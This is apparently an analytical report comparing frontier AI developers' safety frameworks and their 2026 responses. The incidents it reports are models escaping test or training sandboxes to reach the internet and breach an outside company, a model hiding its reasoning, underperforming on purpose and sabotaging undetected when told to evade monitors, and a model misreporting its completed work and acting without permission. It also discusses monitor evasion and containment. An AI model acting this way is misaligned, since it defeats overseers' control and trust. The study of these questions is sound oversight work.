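One of the two TCLs is for weapons. A model reaches the other when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the danger, including from high-risk use by its own staff, and if necessary adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

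Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. This safety buffer has no fixed size. If a model triggers the alert but Google judges it still far from the CCL, Google may move the alert threshold. Staff need a way to correct an oversensitive test, but they could also use this one to dismiss a warning that comes at an inconvenient time.

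Each CCL has a recommended security level based on RAND's scale.

| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | SL2+ |
| Research acceleration: Google has used the model to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 |
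| Research automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | SL4 |

Google created SL2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. Google considers it enough for models that could help with weapons because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning leaves out skilled thieves who publish the weights or sell them. For cyberattacks, Google argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, so the benefit of stricter security would not justify the loss of innovation.

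Google's acceleration level is less precise than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic acts at an observed or expected doubling of pace, and OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its Critical level at a five-fold speed-up. Google does not put a number on "substantially". Its wording also describes an acceleration that has already happened, so any early warning has to come from the alert threshold.

### What Google requires during development

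Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It runs lighter checks on later versions after each round of post-training, and repeats the full assessment only if new abilities could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. It says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but it no longer sets a testing interval, which its first framework set at every 6-fold rise in effective compute. Google might not fully assess a model it never releases externally.

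If a model reaches the cyber CCL halfway through development, Google can keep training it only if it protects the weights to SL2+ or judges that its existing security is adequate. The same condition applies when employees start using the model. Only a release outside the company requires a finding, supported by a safety case, that the residual risk of misuse is acceptable.

If the model reaches one of the two research CCLs instead, Google also needs such a finding before high-risk internal deployment. Further training still requires only security for the weights.

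This order is reasonable for misuse. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach unless they steal it, and Google considers its background checks and access limits sufficient for its own staff. The order is harder to defend for the research levels, because a model in reinforcement learning may already have tools and a computer, so it can do damage before anyone formally deploys it. Google leaves out the residual-risk condition for ordinary training at these levels, where it would be most useful.

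### Two developers that each cite the other

Google decides whether a model has reached a misuse level by using a world without generative AI as the baseline, which prevents "risk creep". But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a comparable model has few safeguards. It can also judge its security adequate if it matches the security around similar models.

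The reasoning is correct for one company alone, but it can fail when two companies use it. Suppose Alder and Birch offer equally capable models, and 100 people a year try to use one for a cyberattack. They all choose the model with the weaker filter.

| Attempts Alder's filter stops | Attempts Birch's filter stops | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5 |
| 95% | 80% | 20 |
| 80% | 95% | 20 |
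| 80% | 80% | 20 |

If a is the share that Alder's filter stops and b is Birch's share, the number of successful attacks is:

100 × (1 − min(a, b))

Suppose both start at 80%. Alder says a better filter would achieve nothing because attackers would go to Birch, and Birch says the same about Alder. Each is right, but 15 attacks succeed that would fail if both improved. The same can happen with security for the model weights if both companies are below the recommended level and each cites the other as comparable.

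Real attackers don't all find the weakest product, so improving one filter would usually stop some of them. Google also treats rivals' models as one factor among several. The clause is of little use to a company that is clearly ahead, since no comparable model exists, and matters most for the second and third companies to reach a level.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, but OpenAI says it would announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two companies bound by that condition could not each use the other as an excuse, because each would have to be more protective than the other. If a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, Anthropic must describe those comparisons and have its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the report.

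### What the tiers require at each stage

The OpenAI rows in this table follow its 2025 framework.

| Company and tier | Before further training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Existing ASL-3 security; no separate condition for training | The same | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3; published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
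| Anthropic, automated research | A strong safety argument or matching protections, but only in the two competitor situations | The same; published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | The same two situations; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports |
| Google, misuse CCLs | Recommended or otherwise adequate security | The same | Security and acceptable residual risk |
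| Google, research CCLs | Recommended or otherwise adequate security | The same, plus acceptable residual risk for high-risk uses | Security and acceptable residual risk |
| OpenAI, High | Strong security | For cybersecurity, safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale use, which OpenAI now limits to models with long-range autonomy | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and put them in place | The same | The same |

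OpenAI's Critical tier is the only one that halts training by default for reasons other than security, and OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards that would allow training to resume.

### How outsiders graded the policies

The main independent grades came out before these rewrites. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

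The weakest areas were closely related to this dispute. Companies generally set no numerical limit on risk, named no capability at which they would pause development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown dangers. The researchers may be asking for more than anyone can supply when they ask for a numerical limit, because the risk is so hard to estimate, but naming a capability that would trigger a pause requires only a decision.

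The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in its July 2025 index, using 33 indicators that covered conduct as well as documents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

An overall grade can hide the change that matters most for development. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a company that deleted its only condition for halting training would lose at most about 1.5 percentage points, and could regain them by describing its committees more fully. Graders who only read a company's documents also can't see whether it tests as hard as it promises. METR's review of the August Risk Report came closer to checking this, because METR's staff could compare Anthropic's public reasoning with the private data behind it.

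## July to December 2026: stricter conditions on training itself

Most company policies put their main check just before release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In September, another OpenAI model got past the internet restrictions around its training run. A review before release could not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing or training.

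OpenAI had few rules for this period. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework put the main tests before deployment, with earlier tests only if forecasts suggested a severe risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise describes how the company evaluates risks before deployment.

Testing is also one of the riskier things a developer does with a model. Staff test whether a model can break into computers by giving it tools and hacking tasks, often using a version that rarely refuses. A company that waits for the result before adding controls runs the test without them.

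### OpenAI pauses training

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced two larger delays on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

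Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not resume a training run until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

The new requirements were stricter for more capable models. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, the more capable model it was preparing, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose, along with the company's strictest security level. These are risk tiers in practice, although OpenAI defined them by comparison with particular models instead of by describing abilities.

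The monitors look for unauthorised access, theft of data and attempts to defeat safeguards. If one flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation a monitored model uses as it runs. A job that uses $10 million of this computation would therefore need about $2 million more, which a rival that skipped the monitoring would save.

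### The first model at the Critical level

Astra had no part in the July breach. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had written both conditions into its framework in April 2025.

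By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led assessments. OpenAI based this finding on measured ability, whereas it had assigned its first High ratings as a precaution.

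The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It had not done so by August, so it had to write the controls in the same weeks it needed them.

OpenAI designed the controls to guard against people misusing Astra to attack others and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. Astra could take harmful actions inside the company as well as outside, so during development OpenAI isolated it more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, and monitored its reasoning and actions. Before employees could use Astra, it also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this evaluation as "blocking", meaning that a failure stops the model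 from moving on.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The company told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the framework called for a halt, and OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements. In its defence, the halt applied only to models that had reached Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until the safeguards existed. Yet when it set protections for outside users, OpenAI had treated models as having any ability it could not rule out. If it had done the same in August, it would have had to halt development completely.

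OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced its suspicion. In that time the company wrote the standard, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

A new version of the framework would make the standard easier to check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite was under way, and in late September OpenAI was still working on a document to codify its training practices. In early December, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest.

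### A second stop, and a model that OpenAI did not release

On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule from August should have ended the run within about 50 minutes of the escape.

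OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system that can end a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This fixes the mechanical failure but helps less with the confusion over whether to stop, which probably took up most of the two and a half hours.

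On 28 September, during the stop, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the models whose training it had paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

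GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. This trade-off makes reinforcement learning hard to do safely, because rewarding a model for getting past obstacles may also teach it to get past safeguards.

OpenAI had rejected the finished product but hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later models from it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as a normal part of business, according to thezvi.

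### What a safety case for a training run must argue

At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting why a frontier reinforcement-learning run is safe enough to proceed. It wants these documents eventually to become full safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases for decisions about development, including training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI doubted that it could match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

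A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that will keep changing until the run ends, whereas one for an aircraft describes a finished design. OpenAI's guidelines divide the argument into alignment training, containment and monitoring. The developer has to argue that the run is unlikely to teach the model harmful behaviour, that a model which misbehaves anyway can't reach anything important, and that someone will notice and stop it in time.

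Evidence on alignment training comes from checking the training tasks and testing how the model behaves. A model that earns rewards for cheating learns to cheat, so OpenAI recommends having both people and AI agents check the tasks, and penalising models that exploit them. One of OpenAI's behaviour tests, based on the July breach, gave models extremely hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did.

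Even a perfect score leaves some risk. If a model misbehaves in none of n tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. If a training run then gives it M similar opportunities, the number of attempts to expect could be as high as:

3M / n

With 300 clean tests and 1,000 opportunities, the formula gives an upper limit of 10 attempts. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take 30,000 clean tests. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in training, but a model may recognise a test. OpenAI recommends measuring how often this happens and setting a limit above which work stops. Good behaviour may not last through further training either, since GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor.

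OpenAI's evidence for containment comes from having its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. It also decided to train frontier models with no live internet access.

Containment is probably the strongest part of the case, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the model will try to do. But the attackers may miss a gap, and a model that improves during training may become better at finding gaps than the model that tested the barriers. The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter isolation rules.

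OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded July activity through it. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though the engineers already knew about the incident when they built the system. The September alarm is better evidence that the system can detect something new.

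The weakest point is monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra controlled its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these findings mostly came from tests in which it had asked the model to hide, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in the reasoning.

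Lower monitorability also weakens some of the evidence for alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 1,000 times and the monitor caught 90%, giving 900 flags, while Astra got 450. If the monitor also caught 90% of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 500 times. If it caught only 60%, Astra misbehaved 750 times, and the improvement is half as large as it looks. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but flags alone can't show by how much.

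The three parts are also less independent than they seem. If each fails in 10% of runs, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one run in 1,000. But suppose that in 2% of runs the model is deceptive enough to defeat both the alignment tests and the monitor. In those runs only containment remains, and it fails 10% of the time. This alone adds:

0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one run in 500

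A good safety case would therefore examine whether a single cause could defeat several protections, instead of listing each protection and its success rate.

### Who approves the case

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run. Staff also record dissents and imagine beforehand how the run might go wrong. thezvi thought the full list would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out, but not enough for sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too, and he wanted the company to count any attempt to get around a safeguard as an incident, even a failed one. That seems right, because a failed attempt gives warning without causing damage.

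Another critic, Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train models this way only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with anyone else, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it is limited and the company pays for it, but not if the possible damage is unlimited.

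*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The rule is much stronger than the September aspiration, but approving so many jobs could become routine, and a safety case for a small experiment may be no more than a completed form.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. These checks could reveal whether a safety case is sound, but the article doesn't mention any power for the evaluators to stop a run.

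### Reviews between stages

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and the reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards.

The protections change because the model's access changes. During research, OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. In internal deployment, employees want the model to work with their messages, code and internal systems, which an isolated model can't do, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, monitoring and limits on what the model may do.

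The review before internal use is the most important of the three, because until then containment can compensate for mistakes in the other two parts of the safety case. Much of that protection is gone once internal use begins. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it apparently won't review every model. A committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation may also oversee them.

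### Anthropic delays pretraining

In August, Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive announced a larger delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted to improve weight security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was not responding to an incident.

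Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay in pretraining its next model if it isn't satisfied in January, while smaller research projects continue. The company has begun requiring its most sensitive models to be trained and run on clusters with tightly restricted access. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it now assesses how major new algorithms affect safety and monitorability before using them in training. According to Scripps News, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

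Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to delay different stages of training. Better security for the weights has to be ready before pretraining creates them, while the model's own actions matter more once reinforcement learning gives it tools. A complete rule would need conditions on both stages, but OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases do not cover pretraining.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the law should require risk assessments at other stages as well as commercial release, including when a company starts training a frontier model and when its staff start using it. He describes Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

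Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its improvements are sufficient. But the post also cites Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company had already told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check any future delay.

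thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a broader objection. Amodei's position assumes that careful work at a moderate pace can make the risks acceptably small. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models but thinks that Anthropic's best practices still fall far short of what is needed. If he is right, six weeks of better security improves the odds of a project that should not go ahead on these terms.

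### How Google and Meta compare

Google's April framework requires only adequate security for the weights before training continues, not any of the three parts of OpenAI's safety case. Google may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders can't hold it to rules they haven't seen.

Meta's 2025 promise to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk is stronger, because it covers more than theft. But it takes effect only after Meta has decided that a model is critical. The July models caused their damage during a test, when a developer may not yet have made that decision.

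### One model, four gates

A hypothetical company combines Anthropic's condition on pretraining with OpenAI's three later reviews. It plans to build a model called Plover, and all the figures below are invented.

| Gate | What the company checks | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Can hired attackers copy a dummy file of weights within 30 days? | They copy it in nine | Pretraining starts seven weeks late; smaller experiments continue |
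| Before reinforcement learning | Is there a safety case for alignment training, containment and monitoring? | The monitor misses four of 50 replayed incidents, all in very long tasks | The head of safety refuses approval until engineers fix the monitor |
| Before internal use | Does Plover stay within its permissions, and how well can it hack? | It behaves well but reaches the highest cyber tier | 200 named employees may use it, with all use monitored |
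| Before release | Does it resist misuse, and does it report its work honestly? | It claims to have finished work it hasn't done in 4% of tests, up from 1.5% for its predecessor | The company shelves it and returns the base model to training |

On day 18 of reinforcement learning, the monitor reports that Plover is trying to bypass its internet restrictions. Staff can't dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes, so they stop the run. They find that one task needed a file available only online, and that Plover had learned to look for a way around the restrictions. They remove the task, return to a copy of the model from day 15 and repeat three days of training.

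If the company had checked Plover only before release, it would have found the dishonesty but missed the other problems until they caused damage. The weights would have spent months on servers that attackers could enter in nine days, and Plover would have kept looking for a way onto the internet.

The earlier gates are also easier to enforce. A company that refuses to start pretraining loses chip time, but can use some of it for other work. By the last gate, it has spent the whole training budget and customers may be waiting, so managers will be most tempted to explain away a bad result at that point.

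### Tiers written beforehand, or decisions made one at a time

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that it applied an existing tier. The company had published the Critical threshold 16 months earlier, it acted on a suspicion before it had proof, and it required protection during development, as its framework said it would. Without a written threshold, it might have argued over whether Astra's hacking skill mattered until the model was ready to sell.

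The other decisions look much more like separate judgements.

| Decision | What prompted it | What the company had published beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, August | It can't rule out the Critical level | The threshold and a duty to halt, but not the safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, early evidence about Astra and rapid internal progress | No rule that set the scope or length of such a pause |
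| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | A model reaches the internet | A duty to pause the affected activity, but not all the other runs |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Less honesty and more unauthorised action | No numerical limit for either |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | It decides to meet a higher standard | No tier that required the delay |

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors, and Amodei presented the later start as voluntary. The company had also told investors about the delay two weeks before it announced that it had met its automated-research threshold.

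Case-by-case decisions are not necessarily worse than written tiers. No one had written a tier for a model that becomes less honest from one version to the next, and OpenAI was right not to wait for one. A company that followed only its written thresholds would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Judgement also let OpenAI restart safety research before other work.

The drawback is that nobody can predict the next decision. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, when it already had a strong product on sale. Anthropic delayed pretraining while it was releasing other new models. Neither company has shown what it would do if it were behind a rival and short of money, which is when a written rule would be most useful.

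OpenAI could now turn several of these decisions into a real tier, because it has a threshold, safeguards and a sequence of reviews that it could require automatically for the next Critical model. But it has described most of the new conditions in blog posts. California can penalise a company for breaking its published safety framework, and a blog post probably doesn't count as one.

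## November and December 2026: proposals for shared capability limits

A company that stops training while its rivals continue loses ground to them. On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed rules for all the leading developers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want shared limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a law that would slow the use of AI to build better AI and let regulators block training.

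OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had similarly suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect any project above a set level of capability or computation.

The idea returned in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the breach of Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he now believed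 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman also told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that people would stay in control of it, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a measure for deciding when to stop.

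### OpenAI's two principles

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and agree on a first limit that none would cross until they could monitor models better. He expected AI to help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and doubted that monitoring would improve as fast.

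Eight days later, Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to set evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

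The second principle is that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This is an if-then commitment like those Karnofsky described in 2024, except that all developers would share the same thresholds and conditions. For the first threshold, the condition would mainly concern monitorability. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds by perplexity and other evaluations.

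Perplexity suits the second principle better than the first. A developer can use it to compare successive models, but it has no human baseline, because people don't read by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, and called this "a very deep question" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

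### How perplexity works

The developer sets aside some text that the model hasn't trained on. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the tester records the probability it gave to the one that actually came. The negative logarithm of this probability is the model's "surprisal", as Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains. It is close to zero when the model was confident and right, and large when the model thought the token unlikely. The average surprisal is the loss, which is also the quantity that pretraining tries to reduce. Perplexity is its exponential:

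perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The average loss is 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.2. This is about the same uncertainty as having three equally likely options for each token. An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and 1.8 gives 6.0.

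OpenAI publishes the average loss, which it calls log-perplexity. It measures the loss on text from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The perplexities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Average loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
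| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

The differences look small because they are averages over many predictions, most of which are probably easy. A model that already predicts the punctuation and common phrases can only improve on the tokens that require it to understand the program.

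### Why perplexity appeals as a trigger

A developer can calculate the loss throughout pretraining, whereas a test of hacking skill usually has to wait until the model can follow instructions and use tools. If companies agreed on a first loss limit of 0.72, a developer whose run had reached 0.73 could stop there, keep the model and work on its monitoring.

A perplexity limit also accounts for better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. If a new method lets a company reach a loss of 0.72 with a third of the compute, the limit still applies. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity made this argument for the measure.

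Exams stop being useful once every new model passes them, but loss can keep falling as long as models' predictions improve. A raw model is also probably less likely to deliberately underperform on a test of its loss than on an exam about weapons, because pretraining directly rewards good predictions.

### Where perplexity can mislead

Scores depend on the tokenizer, the program a company uses to cut text into tokens. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary alone can lower the score. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte document equally well, each with a total surprisal of 1,600, but one model's tokenizer cuts the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 800.

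| | 1,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Bits per byte divides the total surprisal by the document's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might need to report this figure. Microsoft has avoided the problem for now by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

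The choice of text is harder to settle. A model trained heavily on code will do well on OpenAI's test even if it knows little biology. Models may also train on the text if it is public, but outsiders can't check the score if it is secret. An independent body could keep the text and run the test itself, but companies would have to let it use their unreleased models. At present, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

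A binding limit would also reverse the usual incentive to report a good score. If a loss below 0.72 triggered a halt, a company could leave one programming language out of pretraining to raise the model's loss on test text in that language, then teach the model the language later.

The most damaging weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect much of what developers do after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. On OpenAI's own graph, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 a little below GPT-4's score might have allowed GPT-5.2, although it was far better at reasoning and programming. This is why OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations as well is essential.

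Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because some tokens are impossible to predict, so the same drop in loss could be a modest gain or a large one. If the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70, the model has removed 23% of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65.

Finally, a perplexity score does not directly measure any particular harm. Two models could have the same score even if only one developer had removed virology papers from the training data. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a reason to stop before reaching unfamiliar loss levels, but it also means that a limit of 0.72 has no more scientific basis than one of 0.70 or 0.74. Perplexity would work best as a signal to stop and run more specific tests, which is how defenders of compute thresholds want to use compute.

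### What a monitorability test would measure

OpenAI wants a company that has reached the limit to show that people can still detect bad behaviour. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

A test could give a model several hundred tasks, tell it to sabotage some of them without being noticed, and record how many attempts the monitor catches. Testers could then repeat the test while hiding the model's written reasoning from the monitor, to see how much the monitor depends on it. They would also need to count false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would produce nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff who had to check every alarm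 might soon start to dismiss them.

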